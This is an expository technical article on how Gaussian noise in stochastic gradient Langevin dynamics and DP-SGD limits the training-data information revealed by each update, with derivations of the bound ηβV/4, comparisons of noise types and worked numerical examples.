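# How Gaussian noise limits what each gradient step reveals about the training data

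## Noisy gradient descent and the measurement of leakage

Noisy gradient descent trains a machine-learning model by adding random noise to each small correction to the model. The correction depends on the training data, so anyone who sees it learns something about those data, but the noise reduces how much they learn. Information theory can quantify this reduction by treating the training algorithm as a communication channel, with the data as input and the model as output. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) applies this approach to single steps, treating each update as one use of an additive noise channel, which adds random noise to its input. The leakage is the information that gets through the channel.

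### The update rule

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern neural network often has billions. We write W for the list of parameters and d for its length. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, such as a photograph with its label, and the goal of training is to make the average loss over the training set small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

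Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, instead averages the gradients of a small group of b examples, the minibatch, into one vector g. It multiplies g by a small number η, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters. It then repeats this with another minibatch, often for many thousands of updates.

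Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) has the same update with one extra term:

W(t) = W(t-1) − η·g + √(2η/β)·ξ

Here W(t-1) and W(t) are the parameters before and after update t, and g is the minibatch gradient at W(t-1). The vector ξ holds d fresh random numbers, each drawn independently of the data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor in front of ξ scales the noise so that each parameter receives a random push of variance 2η/β. The number β is the inverse temperature, a term from physics, where Langevin's equation describes a particle jostled by the molecules around it. The hotter the particle (the smaller β), the more it jitters.

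With η = 0.01 and β = 10,000, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. If the gradient for some parameter is 0.5, the data move that parameter by 0.005, about 3.5 times the noise's standard deviation. If η is cut to 0.0001, the move shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.00005, but the noise shrinks only tenfold, to 0.00014, because it is proportional to the square root of η. The noise is then almost three times as large as the move.

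### Where the noise came from

The original purpose of adding noise to gradient descent was to do Bayesian statistics on large datasets with little computation, not to protect privacy. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) proposed the method. Bayesian statistics aims to find the posterior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each setting of the parameters is, given the data and prior beliefs. Ordinary gradient descent heads for a single setting. With the right amount of noise, the parameters keep moving and, in the long run, visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

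*Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) starts from the standard observation that SGLD approximates a continuous random motion. Under suitable conditions on the loss, that motion converges to the Gibbs distribution, whose density at W is proportional to exp(−β·F(W)), where F is the average training loss. The larger β is, the more the probability concentrates near the minimum of F. If the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the data (with a term for the prior), and β equals the number of training examples, the Gibbs distribution is exactly the posterior. Welling and Teh's update, rewritten for the average loss, has this β, which sets the right amount of noise.

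Welling and Teh also let the step size shrink during training. Early on, the randomness from the choice of minibatch outweighs the injected noise, and the method behaves like SGD. Later the injected noise dominates, and the method becomes a sampler. They saw this crossover in a toy problem with two parameters and 100 data points, where the sampled distribution was also very close to the true posterior. They also claimed "in-built protection against overfitting", where a model learns the accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. They based this claim on the general merits of Bayesian methods and gave no bound.

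Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, used information theory to bound how much a noisily trained model can depend on its data, and therefore how far its performance on the training data can differ from its performance on new data. Their proof requires independent noise in every update, and they state that it does not cover plain SGD. In this line of work, then, the noise is included partly because the proofs require it. SGLD remains a popular test case for such theory. For example, the 2025 paper *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* uses it to study diffusion models, which underlie many image generators.

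Noisy gradient descent is also used to protect privacy. Trained models can leak their training data. For example, attackers have recovered images of faces from a facial recognition system. The usual standard of protection is differential privacy. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs, Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ. When ε and δ are small, the output's distribution is nearly the same with or without any one person's record, so an observer can learn little about that record from the output.

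In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) considered training normally and adding noise only to the finished model. But nobody has a tight description of how a neural network's final parameters depend on one record, so the noise would have to cover the worst conceivable case, and that much noise would destroy the model. The effect of one record on one update is much easier to control, so they add noise during training instead. Their method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to each coordinate, divides by the batch size b and takes an ordinary step. Apart from the shortening, this is an SGLD update with β = 2b²/(ησ²C²), so results about one method often carry over to the other.

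Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) showed in *Privacy for Free* that SGLD, as used in Bayesian inference, is differentially private without modification if the step size is small enough. Practitioners should be careful with this result. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) showed that, for some problems, stopping SGLD partway can give arbitrarily weak privacy even when a sample from the exact posterior would be arbitrarily private.

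### Information in nats

Measuring leakage takes one basic quantity and a few rules. The basic quantity is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y)/Q(y) )

The sum is over all outcomes y and becomes an integral for continuous quantities such as parameters. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

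The divergence between P and Q depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the example of a fair die and a loaded die that only lands on even numbers. The divergence of loaded from fair is finite (ln 2, or 0.69 nats) because rolls of the loaded die make the fair die look less and less likely but never rule it out. The divergence of fair from loaded is infinite because the first odd roll of the fair die rules out the loaded one.

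Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average amount that seeing Y tells about X. To compute it, take the distribution of Y for one particular value x, find its KL divergence from the overall distribution of Y, and average over the values of x:

I(X;Y) = average over x of D( P(Y | X = x) ‖ P(Y) )

Let X be one bit, set by a fair coin toss, and let an instrument report it correctly 90% of the time. Overall, the reading Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X is 0, the reading is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. The divergence is the same when X is 1, so I(X;Y) = 0.368 nats. A perfect instrument would convey the whole bit, which is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and an instrument that was right half the time would convey nothing.

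The conditional mutual information I(X;Y | Z) is the average amount that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. If the instrument takes a second, independent reading of the same coin, that reading adds only 0.146 nats for someone who has the first, because much of its information is redundant. Knowing Z can also make Y more informative. Suppose a person flips the bit X or leaves it alone according to a secret coin toss Z, then publishes the result Y. Y reveals nothing about X on its own, but together with Z it determines X. Training partly resembles this second case, because new parameters reveal much more to an observer who can subtract the old ones.

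The chain rule says that information from several sources adds up, so long as one counts only what each source adds to the ones before it:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

For the two readings this is 0.368 + 0.146 = 0.514 nats. The rule extends to any number of terms, so it suits a training run of many updates.

The data processing inequality says that handling a message cannot add information about its source. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then

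I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose a clerk copies the first reading and makes a mistake one time in ten. The copy is right about the coin 82% of the time and carries 0.222 nats of information about it, down from 0.368. No analysis of the copy alone can recover the lost information. This limit applies only to processing the result already obtained, so it does not cover looking at the coin again or training further on the same records.

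### Three observers

How much leaks depends on what the observer gets to see. Let S be the training set and B(t) the minibatch at update t.

An observer who sees the parameters before and after an update sees one use of the channel. The leakage is I(B(t); W(t) | W(t-1)), and for SGLD it is at most ηβV/4 nats, where V is the variance of the minibatch gradient. Such observers exist in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train on their own data and send their results to a central server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the standard private algorithms for this setting disclose intermediate updates by design.

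A more powerful observer sees the whole parameter trajectory, W(1) to W(T), so the leakage is I(S; W(1), …, W(T)). This observer could be an outsider with access to a company's saved checkpoints. The usual privacy analysis of DP-SGD also assumes such an observer, since it adds up the privacy loss from every step. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) objects that real adversaries rarely see the intermediate parameters.

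Attackers usually see only the final model, either as a file of parameters or through queries, and in that case the leakage is at most I(S; W(T)). The literature on auditing, which tests privacy claims by attacking trained models, has names for the two levels of access. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) uses "full state" for access to internal training information such as checkpoints and "hidden state" for access to only the final weights, and describes hidden-state access as closer to practice.

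The final model is part of the trajectory, so by the data processing inequality it can never leak more:

I(S; W(T)) ≤ I(S; W(1), …, W(T))

The same holds for an average of the parameters over the run, or for anything else computed from the trajectory alone. It is harder to say whether the final model leaks much less than the full trajectory. It seems that it should, because later noise is added to whatever the early updates revealed, but *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which hiding every intermediate step does not improve the differential privacy guarantee at all. That loss function is a deliberate worst case and mutual information is an average, so the result does not settle how many nats a typical final model leaks. For each of the three observers, the question is how large the leakage can get, given the step size, the noise, the number of updates and the data.

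## The leakage bound for one noisy update

An observer who has the parameters before and after an update can subtract one from the other, which leaves

W(t-1) − W(t) = η·g − σ·ξ

where σ² is the variance of the noise on each parameter. This difference contains everything new that the update reveals. The scaled gradient is the signal, so the leakage depends on how much the signal varies from one possible minibatch to another, compared with the size of the noise. The bound is

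I(B(t); W(t) | W(t-1)) ≤ η²V/(2σ²)

For SGLD, σ² = 2η/β, so the right-hand side equals ηβV/4. Here V is the variance of the minibatch gradient at the previous parameters, averaged over their possible values.

### The premises

The argument assumes that the observer knows the previous parameters but not the noise, that the minibatch enters the update only through the gradient, that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the data, and that the gradient has finite variance.

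The bound still holds for an observer who does not know W(t-1), provided the minibatch is new to the training run. W(t-1) is then independent of the minibatch, so not knowing it only makes the signal harder to detect. If training has used the same examples before, W(t-1) already depends on them, and W(t) can carry far more information about them than the latest update contributed. In that case, the bound covers only what the update adds for an observer who already knows W(t-1).

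The formula also requires that the minibatch affect W(t) only through the gradient. If a program doubles σ whenever the batch contains a certain patient's record, and the gradient is the same with or without that record, then V is zero and the formula gives zero leakage. But with a thousand parameters, the observer can tell from the scatter of the changes whether σ doubled, and can therefore be almost certain whether the batch contained the record. A step size computed from the same batch would cause a similar problem.

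The noise must be independent of the data. If a program seeded its random number generator with the contents of the minibatch, the minibatch would determine the update, and an observer who guessed the right minibatch could confirm the guess exactly. Each update must also use newly drawn noise. If two successive updates used the same ξ, the observer could cancel the noise by subtracting one update from the other.

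Keeping the noise secret matters in practice because computers generate random numbers from a seed. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate ξ, remove it and recover g exactly. The leakage is then whatever the exact gradient reveals, no longer limited by β. For continuous data, this leakage is typically infinite, as Pensia and colleagues point out for plain SGD.

If V is infinite, the bound is infinite, although the true leakage may still be finite. V is always finite when the training set and gradients are finite, so the assumption that V is finite mainly matters for theoretical data distributions with very heavy tails. Pensia and colleagues make the stronger assumption that no gradient anywhere is longer than some constant L. DP-SGD satisfies this by shortening long gradients.

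The argument requires few other assumptions. The loss can have any shape, and the update direction does not have to be a gradient of the loss. A fixed transformation of the old parameters, such as shrinking them all by 1%, does not change the bound because the observer can apply it too. Rounding or otherwise processing the new parameters cannot add information, by the data processing inequality. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, requires a small adjustment. Pensia and colleagues analyzed a version that adds separate noise to the parameters and to a stored velocity. An observer who sees both gets two noisy copies of the same gradient, so the bound doubles.

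### Deriving the bound

Fix the previous parameters at some value w, and write Y for the observed difference η·g − σ·ξ. Pensia and colleagues bounded the information in Y with differential entropy, h, which measures how spread out a continuous random quantity is. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the quantity's probability density. Mutual information is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy left when the minibatch B is known:

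I(B;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y | B)

For a given minibatch, η·g is a constant vector. Adding a constant shifts a distribution without changing its entropy, so h(Y | B) is the entropy of the noise, (d/2)·ln(2πeσ²).

Nobody knows h(Y) exactly, because it depends on the distribution of the gradients. But its largest possible value is easy to find. The signal and the noise are independent, so their variances add, and the total variance of Y over all d coordinates is η²V + dσ². Among all distributions with this total variance, the one with the most entropy is the Gaussian that spreads the variance evenly over the coordinates. Its entropy is (d/2)·ln(2πe(η²V + dσ²)/d). Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

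I(B;Y) ≤ (d/2)·ln(1 + η²V/(dσ²))

The published version has L² in place of V because it uses the cap on the gradient's length instead of the gradient's variance. Since ln(1+x) is at most x, the logarithmic bound is at most η²V/(2σ²).

The other derivation uses KL divergence and goes straight to η²V/(2σ²). Mutual information is the average divergence of P(Y | B) from the overall distribution P(Y), which is unknown. Replace P(Y) with any convenient reference distribution Q. For each minibatch and each outcome,

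ln(P(Y | B)/Q(Y)) = ln(P(Y | B)/P(Y)) + ln(P(Y)/Q(Y))

Averaging both sides gives

average of D(P(Y | B)‖Q) = I(B;Y) + D(P(Y)‖Q)

The last term is never negative, so the average divergence from Q is at least the mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis on this fact, which makes it possible to use a reference that can be computed, though a poor choice gives a looser bound.

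In their Lemma 8, Wang, Gao and Calmon use a Gaussian centered on the mean signal, with the same variance σ² as the noise. Given the minibatch, Y is also Gaussian with variance σ², but centered on η·g. The divergence between two Gaussians with variance σ² and centers a and c is ‖a−c‖²/(2σ²). It is the average of the log density ratio, (‖y−c‖² − ‖y−a‖²)/(2σ²), when y is drawn from the Gaussian around a. The average of ‖y−c‖² is then ‖a−c‖² + dσ² and the average of ‖y−a‖² is dσ², so the dσ² terms cancel.

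Here the distance between the centers is η times the distance of the gradient from its mean. The average square of that distance is η²V, so

I(B;Y) ≤ η²V/(2σ²)

The KL calculation gives exactly the logarithmic bound if the reference Gaussian has the larger variance σ² + η²V/d, which is the average variance of Y per coordinate. The simpler formula is looser because it ignores the extra variance that the data add to Y.

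A third route comes from communication theory. Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved that information and estimation error are linked in any channel with Gaussian noise. Let a = η²/σ² be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and let mmse(a) be the average squared error of the best possible estimate of the gradient from Y. Then

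dI/da = ½·mmse(a)

This follows from treating the noise as many thin layers added one after another. Each layer destroys a little information, equal to what someone who has the output after that layer would learn from seeing the output before it. Because the layer is thin, this amount is half the difference in signal strength between the two outputs times the estimation error, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the signal. Adding up these amounts over all the layers gives the mutual information.

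When a is zero, the output is pure noise, the best estimate is the mean gradient, and the error is V. A stronger signal can only reduce the error, so the mutual information is at most ½·a·V, which is η²V/(2σ²) again. The bound loses accuracy as the signal gets stronger because it keeps the error fixed at V, even though the observer can then estimate the gradient better.

### A worked example

Take the earlier settings, η = 0.01 and β = 10,000, with a minibatch of b = 100 independent examples and d = 1,000 parameters. Let the gradient variance of one example be v = 10, so that V = v/b = 0.1. The noise again has a standard deviation of 0.0014 per coordinate, and the bound is

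ηβV/4 = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 / 4 = 2.5 nats

or about 3.6 bits for the whole batch of 100 examples.

The bound for a single example is much smaller. Suppose the observer knows the other 99 examples. Then the only uncertain part of the minibatch gradient is the last example's contribution, which is its own gradient divided by b. The variance of that contribution is v/b², so, as Wang, Gao and Calmon show, the leakage about the example is at most

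ηβv/(4b²) = 0.025 nats

An observer who does not know the other examples learns no more than this, because when the examples are independent, knowing the others can only increase what the update reveals about the remaining one.

The logarithmic bound for the batch is 500·ln(1.005) = 2.494 nats, almost the same as the simple bound of 2.5. If the variance is spread evenly, the gradient moves each parameter by about 0.0001 from its mean, one-fourteenth of the noise. If the model had two parameters and the same V, each would move by about 0.0022, more than the noise, and the logarithmic bound would be ln(3.5) = 1.25 nats, half the simple bound.

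The number of parameters can be misleading, though. If the gradient of a thousand-parameter model varies in only two directions, and equally in both, 1.25 nats is again a valid bound. In general, if the gradient has variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal directions, the maximum-entropy argument gives the bound ½·Σ ln(1 + η²λᵢ/σ²), which is exact when the gradient itself is Gaussian.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, use this kind of formula in reverse. They set a limit on the leakage in each round of federated learning and solve for the noise that achieves it. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1 nats for the batch would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.0071, five times the original. Finding the principal directions is impractical for a very large model, so they also propose adding noise to the data, which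 have far fewer dimensions than the parameters. By the data processing inequality, a model trained on the noisy copy cannot reveal more about the original data than the copy does.

They also prove a result that helps to interpret a leakage of 2.5 nats. If an attacker tries to reconstruct k unknown numbers from the parameters, the average squared error per number is at least

(e^(2h/k)/(2πe)) · e^(−2I/k)

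where h is the entropy of the unknown numbers and I is the leakage. For independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, the first factor is that variance, which is the error of an attacker who just guesses the mean. If the batch hides only one such number, 2.5 nats could let the attacker cut the error to e^(−5), or 0.7% of its original size. If it hides 78,400 of them, as many as there are pixels in 100 images of 28 by 28, the same leakage can reduce the average error by less than 0.01%. Real pixels are far from independent, which makes h much lower and the guarantee for real images weaker.

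### The step size under three kinds of noise

The signal is always proportional to the step size η, so the effect of η on leakage depends on how the noise changes with η. That relationship differs between published algorithms.

If the noise on the parameters has a fixed variance σ², the bound is η²V/(2σ²), and halving the step size cuts it to a quarter. In Langevin training, the noise variance is proportional to η, so one factor of η cancels. The bound becomes ηβV/4, and halving the step size halves it.

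DP-SGD adds its noise to the gradient before multiplying by η, as the algorithm listing in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024) shows. If the noise on the averaged gradient has standard deviation s, the noise on each parameter has variance η²s², and the bound becomes

η²V/(2η²s²) = V/(2s²)

The bound does not depend on the step size η. An observer who knows η can divide the change in the parameters by it and recover the noisy gradient, so making the step smaller does not reduce the leakage.

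The table compares one update from the worked example with two updates of half the size. All three kinds of noise have the same strength at η = 0.01, and V stays constant. We can add the bounds for successive updates because of the chain rule.

| Noise | Variance on each parameter | Bound for one update | One update, η = 0.01 | Two updates, η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | σ² | η²V/(2σ²) | 2.5 nats | 1.25 nats |
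| Langevin | 2η/β | ηβV/4 | 2.5 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Added to the gradient | η²s² | V/(2s²) | 2.5 nats | 5 nats |

Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates does not change the Langevin total if V stays the same, because T updates of size η give T·ηβV/4, and 2T updates of size η/2 give 2T·(η/2)·βV/4, which is the same number. The total depends on the step size and the number of updates only through their product, which is the elapsed time in the continuous random motion that SGLD approximates. In practice, V is rarely exactly the same for two step sizes, because the parameters follow different paths.

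The logarithmic bound, however, rises when one update is split into smaller ones. With two parameters, one update at η = 0.01 gives 1.25 nats, two at 0.005 give a total of 1.62, and four at 0.0025 give 1.94. The total approaches 2.5 as the steps get smaller, because each update is weaker relative to its noise, so the logarithm makes less difference.

### Factors of two in published bounds

Different papers put different constants in front of what looks like the same bound, and some of the differences come only from notation. Pensia and colleagues apply their result to SGLD with noise of variance η instead of 2η/β, and get ηL²/2 per update. The two variances are equal when β = 2, and ηβL²/4 is then also ηL²/2.

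Other differences arise because a proof gives a looser bound than necessary. For DP-SGD with noise of standard deviation 1 on the averaged gradient, Lemma 8 of Wang, Gao and Calmon implies a leakage of at most v/(2b²) for one example given the others. Another argument in the same paper gives 2v/b², four times as much. It compares the gradients of two independently drawn examples instead of one gradient with the mean. The average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the variance, which doubles the bound. The proof then bounds this distance with the general inequality ‖x−y‖² ≤ 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖², which doubles the bound again. The larger bound is still valid, and the more general argument is needed in their paper for other kinds of noise and other measures of information.

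You can check the constant in a leakage bound against very noisy updates, where the true leakage approaches η²V/(2σ²). A formula with a constant smaller than ½ is wrong or defines one of its symbols differently, while a larger constant gives a valid bound that is looser than necessary.

### How close the bound is to the true leakage

The bound is nearly exact when the noise dominates. Let r = η²V/σ² be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance for a model with one parameter. Guo and colleagues show that for small r the mutual information is

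r/2 − r²/4 + r³/6 − …

and that these three terms are the same for every distribution of the signal. Only the later terms depend on its shape. The bound is the first term, so at r = 0.1 it is about 5% too high. With many parameters, what matters is the ratio for each direction in which the gradient varies. In the thousand-parameter example with evenly spread variance, the ratio is 0.005 per coordinate, and the bound is too high by only about 0.25%.

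The bound is loose when the signal is strong and the observer has little left to learn. Suppose the observer knows everything about the minibatch except one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient's test was positive, and both answers are equally likely. The gradient then has only two possible values. The observer can learn at most one bit (0.69 nats) from the update, but the bound keeps growing with the distance between the two values. The table below shows the bound for one parameter and the true leakage for two kinds of gradient, a Gaussian one and one with two equally likely values. The last column uses the formula that Guo and colleagues give for a two-valued signal.

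| Signal-to-noise ratio r | Bound, r/2 | True leakage, Gaussian gradient | True leakage, one unknown bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.52 | 0.69 |

The row with r = 5 has the same bound as the worked example, 2.5 nats, but the true leakage of the unknown bit is only 0.66 nats. The bound is far too high, even though the observer learns almost the whole bit.

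Rare, large gradients also make the bound loose. Suppose one minibatch in a thousand produces a gradient that moves a parameter by 100 times the noise's standard deviation, and the rest produce a gradient of zero. The rare gradient makes the variance large, so the bound is about 5 nats. The true leakage is below 0.008 nats, because the observer usually learns only that the rare event did not happen, which was already very likely. Making the extreme gradient ten times larger would multiply the bound by 100 but leave the leakage almost unchanged.

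### Laplace and uniform noise

Gaussian noise is a good choice for keeping the leakage low. Pensia and colleagues note that their proof also works for other continuous noise but gives a weaker bound, because Gaussian noise has the most entropy for a given variance. Noise with more entropy lowers the limit on how much the update can reveal about the data.

Wang, Gao and Calmon compare three kinds of noise by the KL divergence between the noise distribution and a shifted copy of itself, which replaces the formula for two Gaussians in the derivation above. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation m, a shift of length x gives x²/(2m²). Laplace noise has a sharp peak and heavier tails. If its average absolute size is m, a shift of x in one coordinate gives exactly

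x/m + e^(−x/m) − 1

The paper's table lists the simpler upper bound x/m, which grows with the shift itself and not with its square.

For small steps, these two formulas give very different results. In the worked example, suppose the gradient shifts each of the 1,000 parameters by 0.0001 from its mean. With Laplace noise of the same variance as before, m is 0.001. The exact formula then gives 4.8 nats, almost twice the 2.5 for Gaussian noise, while the simplified formula gives 100. Laplace noise has an advantage for large shifts because its divergence grows more slowly. At equal variance, its divergence falls below the Gaussian one once a coordinate shifts by more than about 1.8 standard deviations. *Analyzing the Generalization Capability of SGLD Using Properties of Gaussian Channels* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a similar analysis works for any noise whose log-density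 changes at a limited rate, which includes Laplace noise.

Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between −m and m and never falls outside this range. The KL divergence between it and a shifted copy is infinite for any shift, however small, because, as with the loaded die, some outcomes are possible under one distribution and impossible under the other. The KL derivation that uses a shifted copy of the noise as its reference therefore gives no finite bound.

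The leakage can still be finite. Suppose a single bit determines which of two values the signal takes, and the values are a distance x < 2m apart. With probability x/(2m), the output is possible under only one of the two values, so the observer learns the bit for certain. Otherwise, the output is equally likely under both values, and the observer learns nothing. The leakage is therefore exactly (x/(2m))·ln 2 nats.

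If the two values are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the leakage through uniform noise is 0.020 nats. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, it would be at most 0.00125 nats, a sixteenth as much. This ratio grows as the steps get smaller, because the leakage through uniform noise falls in proportion to x and the Gaussian bound falls with x². If each step carried a new bit and uniform noise were scaled as in Langevin training, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would therefore increase the summed leakage by about 40%. The total would grow without limit as the steps got smaller.

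Some optimization methods add uniform noise to help training escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Pensia and colleagues considered noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and added to the gradient before multiplying by η. If no gradient is longer than L, the noisy gradient always lies in a ball of radius 1 + L. Comparing the volumes of the two balls gives a bound of d·ln(1+L) nats per update, which is finite but grows in proportion to the number of parameters d. For d = 1,000 and L = 0.1, the bound is about 95 nats.

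Most of those 95 nats come from the method of proof. In a thousand dimensions, the larger ball has e^95 times the volume of the smaller one, but the noisy gradient rarely reaches the larger ball's outer part, because the gradient and the noise are almost always nearly perpendicular. Limiting the output's entropy by its total variance, as in the Gaussian derivation, lowers the bound to about 8 nats. Replacing the noise with Gaussian noise of the same total variance would lower it to about 5.

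This kind of argument fails if the noise comes from the surface of the ball instead of its interior. All the noise vectors then have the same length, so a candidate gradient is possible only if it lies at that distance from the observed output. Pensia and colleagues conclude that the mutual information is then infinite. It is also infinite if the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to all parameters except one, and the gradient for that one varies continuously with the data, because an observer can then read that gradient exactly.

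## Why the variance of the gradient matters and not its size

A large gradient moves the parameters a long way, but the move reveals nothing about the minibatch if every other minibatch would have caused the same move. Suppose the mean gradient in the worked example (η = 0.01, β = 10,000, V = 0.1) has length 3. An observer who knows the data distribution and the previous parameters can calculate the mean gradient, multiply it by η and subtract the result from the observed change. This leaves the noise and the deviation of the minibatch's gradient from the mean, and only the deviation depends on the examples in the minibatch.

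The average squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its mean plus its variance, here 9 + 0.1 = 9.1. Using 9.1 in place of V would raise the leakage bound from 2.5 nats to 227.5. The larger bound is also valid, but 225 of its nats come from a movement the observer could have predicted.

An observer who does not know the data distribution also learns about it from the update. An update to a medical model might show that a disease is more common than the observer thought. By the chain rule, the total information is what the update reveals about the distribution plus what it reveals about the minibatch to someone who already knows the distribution. The variance limits only the second term.

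### Lipschitz constant, norm, variance and incoherence

The KL derivation compares the update with a reference Gaussian centered on a prediction of the gradient, and the resulting bound is proportional to the prediction's average squared error. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Wang and Mao, 2022) allows any prediction that depends only on the previous parameters. If the prediction is zero, the error is the gradient's expected squared norm, or average squared length. If the prediction is the mean gradient, the error is the variance, which is the smallest average squared error that any allowed prediction can have.

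Pensia and colleagues assume that no possible gradient is longer than L, the Lipschitz constant. L² is therefore at least as large as the gradient's expected squared norm, which is at least as large as its variance.

Negrea and colleagues introduced a fourth quantity, the incoherence, which is the error an imagined forecaster makes when predicting the minibatch gradient from a random subset of the training data. The forecaster uses the exact gradients for examples in the subset and the subset's average gradient for the others.

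In the most useful version, the forecaster knows all the training examples but one. The incoherence is zero unless the missing example is in the minibatch, in which case it is 1/b times the difference between that example's gradient and the average of the rest. The expected squared incoherence is then about v/b². With n training examples, not knowing the mean exactly adds only v/(n−1) to v, or 0.002% for n = 55,000. A forecaster who knows few examples does much worse. In full-batch training with only one known example, the expected squared incoherence is about v, which is n times the variance of the batch gradient. So the expected squared incoherence is below the variance of the batch gradient only if the forecaster knows enough of the data.

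A model with one parameter shows how far apart the four quantities can be. The parameter w is a guess at people's average height in meters, and the loss for a person of height z is (w−z)², so the gradient is 2(w−z). Heights have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and all lie between 1 and 2.5, while w can be anywhere from 0 to 5. The table gives the values for a minibatch of 100 people when w = 0, and the bounds that follow from ηβ = 100.

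| Quantity | Squared value (the variance as it is) | Leakage bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 64 | 1,600 nats |
| Expected norm | 11.56 | 289 nats |
| Variance | 0.0004 | 0.01 nats |
| Incoherence, one person missing | 0.000004 | 0.0001 nats |

The last row gives a limit on the leakage about one person to an observer who knows the other 99 people's data. The other rows give limits on the leakage about the whole batch, so the incoherence is not a better estimate of the same quantity.

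These ratios change during training. When w reaches 1.6, the expected squared norm is still 101 times the variance, but at w = 1.7 the mean gradient is zero and the two are equal. L stays at 8 and would be infinite if w could be any number.

For deep networks, Negrea and colleagues expect the Lipschitz constant to be enormous or infinite. Wang, Gao and Calmon add that it depends only on the network's architecture, so it is the same whether the training labels are correct or random. Gradient norms do depend on the data, and they can easily be recorded in a single training run. They are still in use; *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, for example, relies partly on an older SGLD bound that contains them.

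### Early measurements on image classifiers

In 2019, Negrea and colleagues measured how much smaller the incoherence is than the norm. They used SGLD to train small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained convolutional networks on all three datasets and, on MNIST, also a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 600 units. The training sets had 50,000 to 60,000 images, and the minibatches had 100, or 200 for CIFAR-10. They repeated each experiment 20 to 50 times.

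The sum of the squared incoherences over training was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the sum of the squared gradient norms. The incoherence was smaller when the forecaster knew more of the data, as the theory predicts.

This factor compares a whole minibatch with one example, so it isn't simply the ratio of squared norm to variance. Even if the mean gradient were zero, the squared norm of a minibatch gradient would average v/b, which is b times the v/b² expected for one missing example. With minibatches of 100 or 200, a factor of that size could come entirely from this difference. Only the part of the factor beyond b would be evidence of a large, predictable mean gradient. Still, the experiments show that bounds based on norms greatly overstate what an update reveals about a single example when the others are known.

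### Batch size

The formula V = v/b comes from expanding the squared length of the minibatch gradient's deviation from its mean. This deviation is the sum of the b individual deviations, divided by b. Its squared length is therefore 1/b² times the sum of the individual squared lengths, which average v each, and b(b−1) inner products of deviations from different examples. If the examples are independent, the inner products average to zero, which leaves bv/b² = v/b.

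The bound for one example given the others is ηβv/(4b²), as in the worked example. Doubling the batch size halves the bound for the batch and quarters the bound for the example. If the step size doubles as well, the bound for the batch keeps its original value and the bound for the example is half its original value.

Real examples are often not independent. Let ρ be the average product of two different examples' deviations, divided by v. Then

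V = (v/b)·(1 + (b−1)ρ)

With v = 10, b = 100 and ρ = 0.01, V is 0.199 instead of 0.1, and the bound for the batch rises from 2.5 to 5 nats. If ρ stays at 0.01, no batch size can bring V below 0.1, because averaging does not remove what the deviations have in common. Deviations could have something in common in federated learning, where all the examples on one phone reflect its owner's habits.

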